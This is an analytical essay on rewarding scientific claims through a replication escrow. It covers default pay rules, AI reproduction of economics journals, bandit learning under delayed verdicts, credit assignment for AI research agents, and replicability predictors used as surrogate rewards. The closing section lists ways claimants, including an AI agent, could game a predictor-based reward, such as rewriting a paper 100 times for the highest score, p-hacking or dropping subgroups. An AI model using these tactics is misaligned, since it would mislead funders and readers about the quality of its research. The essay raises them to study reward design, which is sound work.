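Ranking claims by priority leaves some with no chance of being checked. Suppose claim C is 5% likely to be false, has 4 units at stake and costs 2 units to check. Its priority is about 0.1. A check would cost ten times as much as it would be expected to save, so C is not worth checking even with an unlimited budget.

That does little harm when replication only informs readers. But when pay depends on replication, the escrow must either leave C's claimant unpaid or pay for an unchecked claim. Paying for unchecked claims may soon make claimants careless, which would raise the 5%.

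The escrow therefore needs a default rule for claims still unchecked at the deadline. The table shows the income of the careful and careless labs from earlier under four such rules, in rewards per 1,000 periods. In this example, replicators check a random 10% of positive findings and there is no stake.

| What unchecked claims earn | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| The full reward | 74 | 185 |
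| Nothing | 4 | 6 |
| Nothing, but a claim that passes earns ten times the reward | 41 | 56 |
| The reward times the lab's own pass rate on checked claims | 41 | 56 |

Paying in full restores nearly all of the careless lab's original advantage, and paying nothing leaves both labs with almost no income. The other two rules give each lab the average income it would have earned if replicators had checked everything. The careless lab still earns more, so a stake remains useful. Under the third rule, the stake must also be ten times as large.

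The third rule works for any known chance of selection, because the escrow can divide the reward and the stake by that chance. But a claimant's income then depends heavily on luck. Someone with three good findings would usually earn nothing and occasionally earn a very large amount. An AI research agent with thousands of claims could tolerate this better, though rare, large rewards also make a noisy training signal.

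The fourth rule makes income steadier, but the escrow needs enough checks to estimate each claimant's pass rate. The careful lab would have only about eight checked findings in 1,000 periods. This rule suits large laboratories and AI agents better than a junior researcher, who might have no checked claims. The checked claims must also be a random sample, because a lab's pass rate will be unfairly low if replicators check only its most doubtful claims.

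None of these rules can work for a claim that has no chance of being checked, so every claim needs a minimum chance. Suppose the escrow receives 1,000 claims and can fund 100 checks. It could spend 80 on the claims with the highest priority and draw the other 20 by lot from the remaining 920, giving each about a 2.2% chance. The lottery replaces the checks ranked 81st to 100th, so the most valuable ones still go ahead. The draw should take place after claimants submit their files, so that they cannot tidy up only the files that replicators will see.

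A 2.2% chance of being checked deters little by itself. If unchecked claims earned the full reward, the stake would have to be about 47 times the reward before a false claim lost money on average. The lottery is more useful as a source of information. Isager and colleagues note that choosing studies by value rules out the random sampling needed to estimate a field's overall replication rate. If an escrow checked only high-priority claims, it would have no data to show that the true figure for claims like C had risen from the estimated 5% to 30%.

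Claimants could also be allowed to buy a check from a replicator that the escrow chooses. The careful lab's findings pass 53% of the time and the careless lab's 28%, so at a price of 40% of the reward, only the careful lab would gain by buying. Good claims that ranked too low to be selected could then still be checked, unless the claimant can't afford it or the replication costs more than the reward.

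### Reproducing whole journals automatically

If checks were cheap enough, every claim under the escrow could be checked. That is now close to possible for reproduction in fields where the data are already on a computer. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI workflow on 4,452 replication packages (the data and code published with an article) from five leading economics journals. Earlier such projects had covered dozens or hundreds of articles.

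The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). A discrepancy is a mismatch between a published finding and the workflow's result when it repeats the calculation. It need not affect the article's conclusion, and it may come from an error in the workflow, since Schwartz and colleagues also use reproduction to test whether the workflow has understood the original code. The total is also provisional, because the computing is less complete for the appendices than for the articles.

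The share of papers a workflow flags depends heavily on how many numbers it compares. If each number in a paper had a 1% chance of a mismatch, a workflow that compared three numbers would flag 3% of papers, and one that compared 150 would flag 78%. This may partly explain why *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) reports much better results. It covers 92 political science studies that used one statistical method, and targets at most three results in each. Its workflow succeeded in 87% of the studies, and the failures came from incomplete files.

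Few discrepancies are serious. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an exercise by *The Economist* and Refine, a firm that verifies research, on 100 random papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. Several AI models, with a human looking for serious errors, flagged 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports that human teams found coding errors in about 25% of 110 economics and political science papers, leaving aside minor problems such as missing software packages.

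An escrow that treated every flag as a failure would therefore penalize most of the economists in these journals. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) recommends using discrepancy reports to start a conversation in which authors can explain what they did and reviewers can judge whether the difference matters. Software can help sort the discrepancies. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) built a system that traces each one back through its own steps to look for the cause.

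*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of using AI to detect half of the errors in a set of policy papers fell by a factor of about 90 within a year. In July 2026, the best model found 99% of the errors in the paper's main test.

Reproduction that takes few resources changes the order in which other checks are worth doing. Suppose half of the risk that claims A and B are false comes from faults that reproduction can expose, and that it finds 95% of those faults. If both claims pass, the chance that A is false falls from 10% to about 5.5%, and its priority for a full replication falls from 9.5 to 5.2. B's priority falls from 11.9 to 8.2.

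The same workflow can also find claims that deserve more attention. Schwartz and colleagues tested 1,908 articles for sensitivity to small changes in the data. In 963 of them, removing one unit, such as a person or firm, changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Estimates this fragile are good candidates for replication with new data, though they are not necessarily wrong.

### The Replication Engine

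Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, propose a public service that would reproduce computational research at the moment of publication. When an author uploaded a paper to a journal, AI agents would:

1. extract the results from the paper,
2. run the authors' code and compare its output with those results,
3. look for coding errors and irregular data,
4. try other reasonable analyses.

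Each part of the analysis would then get a green badge for full agreement, an amber one for small differences that the author should look at, or a red one for serious errors or gaps. If the journal published the paper, readers would see these results.

Brodeur and Barbarioli want the US National Science Foundation to run a three-year, $10 million pilot. It would cover 2,500 papers from 50 journals in its first year and 15,000 papers by the end of its third, at an average of about $670 each, including the cost of building the system. Scientists publish about 3 million papers a year, so the pilot would reach fewer than one in 500, but most of the cost is in development and later papers should be much cheaper.

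Human attention may then become the scarce resource. If the service raised as many issues per paper as the exercise with Refine, it would raise about 104,000 in its first 2,500 papers. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one person more than 17,000 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. Brodeur and Barbarioli suggest using volunteer graduate students for quality control. It would make sense to send the students only the issues that could change a paper's main result.

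The service would also supply some of the numbers used in the priority rule. A public map would show how unverified claims spread through citations, which gives a rough idea of how much other research depends on each claim. Funders could use the map to decide where to pay for deeper replication by people.

The plan also ties grant funding to the badges. Federal agencies would accept them in grant reports from the second year and, from the third, require them before extending a grant or awarding a new one. Every computational claim would then face some check, so no default rule would be needed at that level. But a false positive caused by chance in the data would still earn a green badge if its code ran correctly, and a replicator would still have to collect new data to expose it.

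## Learning from rewards that arrive late

Claimants need verdicts to learn from as well as to get paid. Researchers whose findings keep failing to replicate can change their methods or topic, and developers can use the verdicts to train an AI research agent. If verdicts take months, claimants keep working without knowing which of their recent claims were good.

The simplest mathematical model of this situation is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each round, a learner chooses one of several options and sees only that option's reward. Here the options are research directions, each round is one claim, and the reward is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it does not. The learner has to try the directions to find the best one, but each claim it makes in a weaker direction is less likely to replicate.

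Regret measures that loss. If μ* is the success rate of the best direction and μₜ is the success rate of the direction chosen for claim t, the regret after T claims is

R = Tμ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

Suppose an AI research agent has ten directions to choose from. Claims in the best one replicate 50% of the time, and claims in the other nine 40%. If the agent spreads 1,000 claims evenly, 900 go to the weaker directions, and its regret is 900 × 0.1 = 90 replicated claims. A good learner's average regret per claim shrinks towards zero as replication results come in.

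### The cost of a delay

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that how much a delay harms learning depends on the kind of problem. In a stochastic problem, each direction has a fixed success rate, and individual outcomes vary by chance. In an adversarial problem, the rewards can change in any way, including the worst possible way for the agent. This can happen without a real opponent, for example if a field runs out of easy discoveries just as the agent moves into it.

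In stochastic problems, delay adds a term to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ ΔᵢGᵢ

Δᵢ is the gap between direction i's success rate and the highest success rate, and Gᵢ is the largest number of claims in direction i that await a verdict at once. The method behind this result runs an ordinary bandit algorithm and keeps a queue of verdicts for each direction. When the algorithm selects a direction whose queue is empty, the agent keeps making claims in that direction until a verdict arrives.

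In adversarial problems, delay multiplies the regret. For these problems, Joulani and colleagues run many separate learners, each of which waits for the verdict on its last claim before making another. With K options and no delay, the regret typically grows like √(KT). With up to G claims awaiting verdicts, it grows like √((G + 1)KT), because each learner receives only a small share of the verdicts.

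Joulani and colleagues could not show that this was the best possible result for bandits. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, later found a better one. For a fixed delay of d rounds, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee is of order

√((K + d)T)

apart from logarithmic factors. The delay now adds to the number of options instead of multiplying it, though it still raises the regret for as long as the learner keeps working.

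Suppose the agent makes 100 claims a day and each verdict takes 90 days. It makes 9,000 claims before it sees the first verdict. If it spreads them evenly over the ten directions, 8,100 go to directions other than the best one, and it ends up with 8,100 × 0.1 = 810 fewer replicated claims than if all had gone to the best. With fixed success rates, this loss occurs only once. It equals 4.4% of the successes that the best direction would have produced in a year, and less than 1% over five years.

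In the adversarial case, the formula gives a regret of about 18,000 on a year's 36,500 claims, compared with about 600 without the delay. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out constants. By the same formula, the agent would need 10 days to bring its average regret down to 0.1 per claim without the delay, and almost 25 years with it. Real research probably falls between the adversarial case and one with fixed success rates, since success rates change as a field matures but seldom in the most damaging way possible.

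The delay in these formulas is a number of claims, not days. Under the same 90-day wait, a human laboratory that makes one claim a month has only about three awaiting a replication result. Fast AI agents therefore make far more uninformed choices during a delay than people do.

The agent can reduce the damage by spreading its early claims across directions. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) show in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* that a popular rule called UCB can do badly when verdicts are delayed. UCB always picks the option with the highest plausible success rate, and that ranking barely changes while no verdicts arrive. An agent using UCB could put 9,000 claims into one weak direction, then 9,000 into the next, and lose up to 8,100 replicated claims across all nine. Successive elimination instead rotates through the directions and drops one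 only when it is clearly worse than another. Its extra loss from a fixed delay does not grow with the number of options. In simulations with 20 options, it did better than UCB once the delay reached about 200 rounds.

Making claims more slowly would also help. About 385 claims per direction are enough to tell a 50% success rate from a 40% one with 80% power. The agent has made that many after 39 days, so the other 5,150 claims it makes before the first verdict add little information. If replications are expensive, it would do better to pause at 39 days until that verdict arrives.

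An escrow will rarely be able to follow all 9,000 claims at once. In *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025) show that a learner in the adversarial case needs to track surprisingly few pending outcomes. Tracking only 100 claims at a time, which gives about one verdict a day, would raise the regret in their formula by only about 2%. The increase is small partly because the long delay already makes the worst-case regret large. In the easier problem with fixed success rates, the agent needs about 3,850 verdicts to compare the ten directions, which would take more than nine years at that pace.

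### Missing and untraceable verdicts

Some rewards never arrive. In *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017) study this problem in online advertising, where a sale may follow an advertisement by weeks. They cite data from the advertising company Criteo in which 35% of sales came within an hour of the advertisement and about 13% came more than two weeks after it. The advertiser observes only sales, so it cannot tell a customer who will buy later from one who never will. If it stops tracking after a fixed time, it misses any later sales, a problem statisticians call censoring.

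A claimant has the same problem if the escrow reports payments but not failures. Suppose that 60% of successful replications are finished before the claimant stops looking, and that 30 of its 100 claims have been paid by then. Counting the unpaid claims as failures gives a success rate of 30%. Vernade and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of observed successes by the number of claims times the chance that a success would have been observed by then. This gives 30 / (100 × 0.6) = 50%, and estimates made this way are right on average.

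The correction does not recover the lost information. By the paper's lower bound, an agent in this position needs about 2.25 times as many claims to rule out a 40% direction in favour of a 50% one. The correction also requires knowing how long successes take, and a new escrow would have no records from which to estimate this. It would be simpler for the escrow to announce failures as well and list the replications that have not started.

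Sometimes the agent gets a reward but cannot tell which claim earned it. A laboratory might receive one quarterly payment for everything that replicated, with no breakdown. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) prove in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* that a learner can do almost as well without labelled rewards as with them, as long as it knows the average delay. It has to stay with one option for long stretches, so that most of the reward it receives comes from that option. Their algorithm also discards rewards that arrive during a buffer period between phases.

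This is reassuring in theory, but it is slow. With an average wait of 90 days, a stretch might have to last a year before most of the payments clearly belonged to one direction, so trying all ten directions once would take a decade. An escrow can avoid the problem by labelling each payment with the claim it is for.

### When failures are reported first

A delay does the most harm when its length depends on the replication's result. In 2005, John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos described a pattern in genetics and clinical trials that they called the Proteus phenomenon. Early replications of a new finding tend to contradict it because of publication bias. A striking contradiction is easier to publish than a confirmation while the original claim is still news.

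Suppose that 60% of the claims in a promising new field would replicate, and that failures are published after six months and confirmations after eighteen. After one year, the literature would contain 40 failures for every 100 claims and no confirmations, so an agent that learned from published replication results would abandon the field.

Lancewicki and colleagues simulated a bandit problem with this kind of bias. News of the best option's successes and the other options' failures took 5,000 rounds to arrive. Ordinary successive elimination discarded the best option. UCB favoured the weaker options at first and never made up the lost reward.

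Their remedy is to calculate the lowest and highest success rates that the missing verdicts could produce. If an agent has made 100 claims in a direction and has heard of 20 successes and 30 failures, the final success rate for those claims will be between 20% (if all 50 pending claims fail) and 70% (if they all succeed). The agent drops a direction only when its best case is worse than another direction's worst case by more than a margin that allows for luck.

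If the delay before a replication verdict is unrelated to the verdict itself, an agent can learn well from the first half of the verdicts to arrive, because they are a fair sample. If the delay may depend on the verdict, Lancewicki and colleagues prove that the agent may have to wait for the slow ones. When two directions differ by 10 percentage points, in some cases no learner can tell them apart until enough time has passed for more than 80% of the verdicts to arrive. Smaller differences require an even larger share.

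*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) starts from the example of a verification service that confirms right and wrong predictions at different speeds and never reports on some of them. Han's algorithm counts every missing verdict as a success and finds the best option by ruling out the others, so it can succeed even if no verdicts ever arrive for the best option. But the guarantee holds only if, for each weaker option, the share of its claims that are missing failures is smaller than the gap in success rate between it and the best option.

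An escrow that counts missing verdicts as successes can make an agent prefer the worse direction. Suppose direction A has a 50% success rate and all its verdicts arrive. In direction B, 40% of claims succeed, 48% fail, and 12% fail without anyone reporting it. Counting the missing verdicts as successes makes B look 52% successful, so the agent would prefer it forever. A better algorithm could not fix this, because the agent would receive the same reports if the missing 12% had been successes and B really were the better direction.

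The escrow can do more about this than the learner can. If it chooses which claims to check at random, the missing verdicts are a random sample, and the agent can average the verdicts it has. If only 10% of claims were checked, the agent would have to make about ten times as many claims to learn the same amount, but it would not be misled. The escrow could also release every verdict a fixed time after submission, whatever the result. Repeated replications would still cause some bias, because small real effects take more studies to settle under the three-valued verdict rule, so claims about them would tend to get their verdicts last.

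### One verdict for thousands of steps

A bandit problem treats each claim as a single choice, but a real AI research agent may take thousands of steps, such as reading a paper, writing a script or excluding an outlier, to produce one claim. The verdict on the claim doesn't show which steps mattered. Deciding how much each step contributed is called the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains models through rewards. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the final token (a word or part of a word) in the whole run gets the reward and every earlier token gets zero.

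GRPO, a widely used training method, has a model attempt the same task several times. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes its use for long tasks in which each attempt earns a reward of either 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two out of eight claims replicate, every step behind those two gets a score of +1.73, and every step behind the other six gets −0.58. A careless step in a successful attempt therefore gets the same score as the idea that made the attempt succeed. If all eight claims fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing. With a 10% chance of success per claim, this happens 43% of the time, after the escrow has paid for eight replications.

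Luck also makes small improvements very hard to detect. Suppose an extra control experiment raises a claim's chance of replicating from 50% to 51%. Detecting this from the verdicts alone, with 80% power, would take about 39,000 claims with the control and as many without it.

Long delays harm both classic methods of estimating a step's value. Monte Carlo learning averages the final outcomes of many runs, and its estimates have high variance. Temporal-difference learning updates the value of each step from the estimated value of the next one, so information about the reward spreads backward gradually. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct a wrong estimate grows exponentially with the number of steps between the action and the reward.

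Many algorithms also discount later rewards. The value of a run from a given step onwards is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting reduces the variance but makes the agent short-sighted. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full value, so the early choice of hypothesis would get almost no credit. With γ at 0.999, it counts for 37%. The 90-day wait does not enter into this calculation, because the agent takes no further steps on the claim while the replicator works. A developer can also choose not to discount for time at all, unlike a human claimant who needs the money.

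RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose, spreads the final reward over the steps that earned it. A neural network learns from completed runs to predict the final reward at every step, and each step receives the change in that prediction. For a claim that eventually replicated, the result might look like this:

| Step | Predicted chance of replication | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a hypothesis | 30% | +0.30 |
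| Adds a better control | 45% | +0.15 |
| Lets test data leak into training | 20% | −0.25 |
| Finds and removes the leak | 60% | +0.40 |
| Claim replicates | 100% | +0.40 |

The agent is now penalised for the leak even though the claim succeeded. The rewards still add up to 1, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing a reward in this way leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Bad predictions slow learning but do not change its goal. In their tests, RUDDER learned much faster than older methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, and it improved scores on Atari games, most clearly where rewards come late.

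Later methods divide the reward more simply. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share and another that fits the total using a random selection of steps. Any method that learns from completed runs needs their outcomes first. RUDDER would learn more from each replication verdict, but it couldn't start learning until the first one arrived after 90 days.

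### What recent training methods improve

Work on language-model agents in 2026 has made it easier to assign credit within long runs. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to answer hard questions by searching through documents. Before and after each search, a fixed copy of the original model estimates how likely the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. The search earns a positive reward if the estimate rises and a negative one if it falls. In the basic version, the sum of these rewards depends only on the estimates at the start and end of the run, so the agent gains nothing by adding pointless searches.

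On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult search questions, this training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are over the untrained models, so ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced part of them. Tao and colleagues also report that their agents started improving earlier in training and learned faster.

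Other methods use different signals to assign credit to each step. *TRCA* (2026) scores individual steps against a rubric, and Faraday's judge also weights each turn. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole run with credit for the single step, and weights the two according to how improbable the model's response was at that step. It had the highest average success rate of the methods compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping. *GraphHCA* (2026) works backwards from the outcome, which avoids training a second large model to estimate the value of each step.

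These methods help when an agent's run is long, but not when the reward arrives long after the run ends. In these tasks, a program can usually check the result as soon as the agent finishes. Tao and colleagues' method also needs the correct answer during training, and nobody has that for a new research claim until the replicator reports. A developer could perhaps apply the method afterwards, using the replicated result as the answer, to see which steps brought the agent closer to it.

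Theory suggests that the wait matters about as much for long projects as for single choices. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, study tasks with many steps where the outcome arrives only after the learner has begun later tasks. If the learner eventually sees the losses for all the actions it could have taken, its regret is of order √(N + D), where N is the number of tasks and D is the sum of all the delays. For a year of the agent's claims, each delayed by 9,000 claims, the regret is again about 18,000.

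### Verdicts on a model that has been replaced

During the ninety days it takes to get a verdict, the developer may update the agent many times or replace it with another model. The verdict then applies to choices that the current model might never make.

If the current model is an updated version of the old one, the training algorithm can correct for the difference by comparing how likely each model is to take a given step. A step that the current model would take twice as often as the old one gets twice the weight. The developer has to record the old model's probabilities when it acts, but does not need to keep the old model running.

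These corrections become unreliable as the models drift apart. If the new model is 1% more likely to take each of 1,000 steps, it is about 21,000 times as likely to produce the whole run, so a few old runs could dominate the training. Tao and colleagues, like many others, limit this by correcting each token separately and capping the effect of large differences. The cap keeps training stable, but the model learns less from old runs because the algorithm ignores many of the steps on which the model has already changed a lot.

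The developer could instead change the model more slowly. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' proof relies on keeping the learning rate, which sets how strongly each verdict changes the learner's choices, below 1/(Ke(d + 1)), where K is the number of options, d is the delay in claims, and e is about 2.72. No option can then become more than about 2.7 times as likely during one delay. With ten options and a delay of 9,000 claims, the learning rate must stay below about 0.000004. Few developers would slow an agent's progress that much to keep old verdicts relevant.

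If an entirely different model has replaced the old one, the old probabilities are of little use. The new model can still learn by studying claims that replicated and claims that failed, but the old success rates may no longer apply. A research direction in which 40% of the old model's claims replicated could be the new model's best one, and the first verdict on its claims there would take another 90 days. A developer who needs a training signal sooner has to reward a prediction of the verdict instead.

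## Predicted replicability as an early stand-in for the reward

A surrogate reward is based on an early signal, such as a predicted chance of replication, instead of the eventual replication result. To be useful, it has to be higher for claims that later replicate than for claims that fail. It also has to stay that way once claimants know that the prediction determines their reward. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first requirement, because researchers have tested their predictors on papers whose authors were not trying to score well on them.

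An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. Replication Index points out that only about 25% of replications in social psychology succeed, so someone who always predicts failure there is right 75% of the time. Accuracy also treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the average over all claims of

(s − y)²

where s is the predicted chance of replication and y is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it does not. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

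### Markets and surveys

In a replication market, people trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing otherwise. Traders who put the chance at 70% have a reason to buy at any price below 0.70, so the price works as a joint forecast. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers answered a survey and then traded on 103 findings, mostly from psychology and economics. The markets were correct for 73% of the findings and the survey averages for 66%, a difference that could easily be luck. Since 49% of the findings replicated, always predicting failure would have been correct for 51%.

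Traders were too optimistic, with an average closing price of 0.63 when only 50 of the 103 findings replicated. Their predictions of failure were more reliable than their predictions of success. Of the 31 findings that traders expected to fail, 28 did, but only 47 of the other 72 replicated.

These prices would make a rather weak reward. The averages that Gordon and colleagues report imply a mean price of about 0.75 for findings that replicated and 0.51 for those that failed. Suppose an escrow paid each claimant a share of the reward equal to the market price, and the market priced claims from the careful and careless labs described earlier equally well. The careless lab would earn about 2.3 times as much as the careful one, only slightly less than the 2.5 times it earns when every positive finding is rewarded. Subtracting 0.51 from every price and scaling up the remainder would bring the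 ratio back to 1.35, but only as long as the average price of failing claims stayed at 0.51.

Markets also depend on the replications they are meant to predict, because their contracts pay out on replications that someone actually attempts (*Replication Markets*, 2020). *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) concludes that markets have some predictive power but that running the replication is much more informative.

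### Predicting from the paper alone

A statistical model is cheaper than a prediction market and predicts immediately. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained a random forest on 131 replications in psychology and economics. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which makes a series of checks, such as whether the sample exceeds a certain size. The model was right about 70% of the time on studies held out of training, compared with 57% for always predicting failure.

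Altmejd and colleagues then registered predictions for 21 new replications before anyone ran them. The model got 71% right, but 62% of those findings replicated, so always predicting success would have done nearly as well. A prediction market on the same 21 findings had a lower average error than the model (0.30 compared with 0.43).

The most useful features were the original study's power, p-value and effect size. The type of claim also mattered. Only 8 of 41 interaction effects replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other findings. (An interaction is an effect that depends on a second variable, such as a treatment that helps women more than men.) Even a perfect model could not reach 100% accuracy, because a replication with 90% power will miss a real effect about one time in ten.

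Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, trained a model on the words of papers to predict whether they would replicate. It was right 65% to 78% of the time on papers outside its training set, about as accurate as a prediction market. It did better with a paper's text than with its reported statistics. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* also found that wording helps predict replication after controlling for facts about the study and its authors.

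In 2023 the same team applied the approach to more than 14,000 psychology papers. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* argues that 388 training papers were far too few, and that the 14,000 came from very different journals and subfields. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicate entries among the 388. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen paper that replicated gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that failed. The published AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Their rebuilt version reached 0.68, then 0.76 after they removed the duplicates and tuned the model.

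So the model's accuracy held up after the correction. But its scores also varied with the style of the writing, which is a more serious problem for a reward. They rose with the number of nouns, for instance, and 75 of 220 measures of language were significantly correlated with them, when about 11 would be expected by chance. Only five passed a stricter test that adjusts for the number of comparisons. A stylistic habit can be a good clue to replicability if careful researchers share it, but anyone can copy a habit such as using more nouns.

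### SCORE's forecasters

SCORE set out to produce something like a credit score for scientific claims. One of its two human teams, Replication Markets, ran surveys and markets. In the other, repliCATS, small groups judged a claim, discussed it and judged it again, and the researchers combined the answers mathematically. *repliCATS-SCORE* lists 38 ways of combining them.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts with 37 replications. Replication Markets had a median accuracy of 73% across its methods, and repliCATS had 68%. Across SCORE as a whole, about half of the papers replicated. With 37 outcomes, each accuracy figure could be off by about 15 percentage points. The Center for Open Science gives higher figures, 78% and 76%, but these are for each team's best-performing measure, and picking the best of many measures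 after the results are known overstates accuracy.

The three automated systems did worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that none could separate claims that replicated from those that did not. The developers had designed the systems to predict experts' opinions, which themselves matched the outcomes only moderately well.

One of the three was a market in which simple trading programs bet against one another. An earlier version had seemed much more accurate, at about 90%, but it scored only 68 of 192 papers, according to Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences. An escrow needs a score for every claim. Random guesses on the other 124 papers would have lowered the market's accuracy to about 64%.

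The same group has since let people and programs trade together. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, describe markets in which 97 researchers took part, covering 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. They conclude that mixed markets mostly matched or beat program-only markets. By average error, this was true in four of the six fields, but the margins and samples were small.

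The result is less encouraging when compared with simple baselines. Seventeen of the 30 claims replicated. The programs alone predicted success for all 30, so they were right 17 times, the same score as predicting success every time without reading the papers. The mixed markets were right 16 times. The closing prices give a Brier score of 0.249 for the programs alone and 0.246 for the mixed markets, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. These programs traded on 41 features of each paper and were not language models, so the result provides little evidence about what a current AI system could do.

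### Three rounds of a public challenge

The best recent test of automated prediction is a competition that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025. Teams could use any automated method, including language models, and received the results of hundreds of earlier replications for training. For each new claim, they were given a description, details of the article and key statistics such as the p-value, and they submitted a score between 0 and 1 without knowing how the replication had turned out.

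Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) gives the results of the first round, in which ten teams rated 132 claims. All of them beat randomly generated scores, but none beat the 0.25 that a constant 50% earns. For the second round, the organisers released the first-round outcomes as extra training data, and every team's best model beat 0.25. The third round's results came out in August 2026, and Tyner, in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, compares all three:

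| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Lead of the top-rated fifth of claims over the bottom-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The last row compares replication rates for the claims that the models rated highest and lowest. In round 3, for example, the rates were 61% and 29%. The ratings still separated better claims from worse ones, but they no longer matched the results. The highest-rated claims replicated much less often than their ratings implied.

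Chance may explain part of the decline, since round 3 had only 41 claims. Those claims also came from a project on health behaviour, whereas the first-round claims came from SCORE, and a model trained on one kind of research may be overconfident about another. An escrow would have the same problem whenever claimants moved into a new field.

*Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose modestly in the second round, from 51% to 63%, when 55% of the claims replicated. The Center for Open Science wants models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone relies on them to evaluate research. Its director, Brian Nosek, told The New York Times (2026) that the machines were picking up some signal but were not accurate enough to use alone.

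### How much waiting a prediction saves

Even an honest predictor may save less time than it seems to. The AI research agent from earlier, which has ten research directions and makes 100 claims a day, needs 129 days to tell a 50% success rate from a 40% one. Making enough claims takes 39 days, and the last verdicts arrive 90 days later.

The agent could instead learn from instant predictions as informative as the human markets' prices. Those prices differed by only 0.24 between successes and failures, so the average prices of the two directions would differ by 0.024. Because individual prices had a standard deviation of 0.21, the agent would need about 1,200 claims per direction to detect the difference. That would take 120 days, nine fewer than without the predictions.

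Predictions of replicability are more useful when replication is slower. The University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research* says that a psychology replication can take an average of 300 days. With that wait, the same predictions would save about seven months.

This comparison assumes that the predictor treats all directions alike. If it scored the weaker direction just 0.03 too high, perhaps because papers in that area follow a style it associates with success, the agent would settle on the wrong direction. More claims would make the agent more confident in that choice.

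### Raising the score without improving the claim

Once the prediction determines the reward, claimants have a reason to change whatever features the predictor uses. Some of those changes would improve the research. Altmejd and colleagues suggest that researchers might stop searching for fragile interactions or test them with larger samples. But they also found that longer papers replicate less often, so authors could shorten their papers until length no longer predicted replication. Either change would raise the score, but cutting pages is much easier than recruiting participants.

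A claimant has plenty of other cheap options:

- If the predictor favours large samples, the claimant can describe 50 measurements from each of 100 people as a sample of 5,000.
- If it distrusts interactions, someone who found that a treatment helps only women can drop the men from the data and report a simple effect.
- If it marks down results that only just reached significance, the claimant can keep trying analyses until the p-value is far below the threshold. When there is no effect, one analysis has a 0.5% chance of a p-value below 0.005, but the best of 100 independent analyses has a 39% chance. (Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower.)
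- If it responds to wording, an AI agent can write the paper 100 times and submit the version with the highest score. If wording moves the score with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best version will score about 12.5 points above the average one.

AI Snake Oil predicts that text-based models will quickly lose their value for this reason. Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that any signal a machine can detect will become a target, and that effort will move away from work the signal does not cover, such as developing better theories. She therefore thinks people will be able to game any AI reviewer, but she would still use AI for basic integrity checks, such as finding fake citations.

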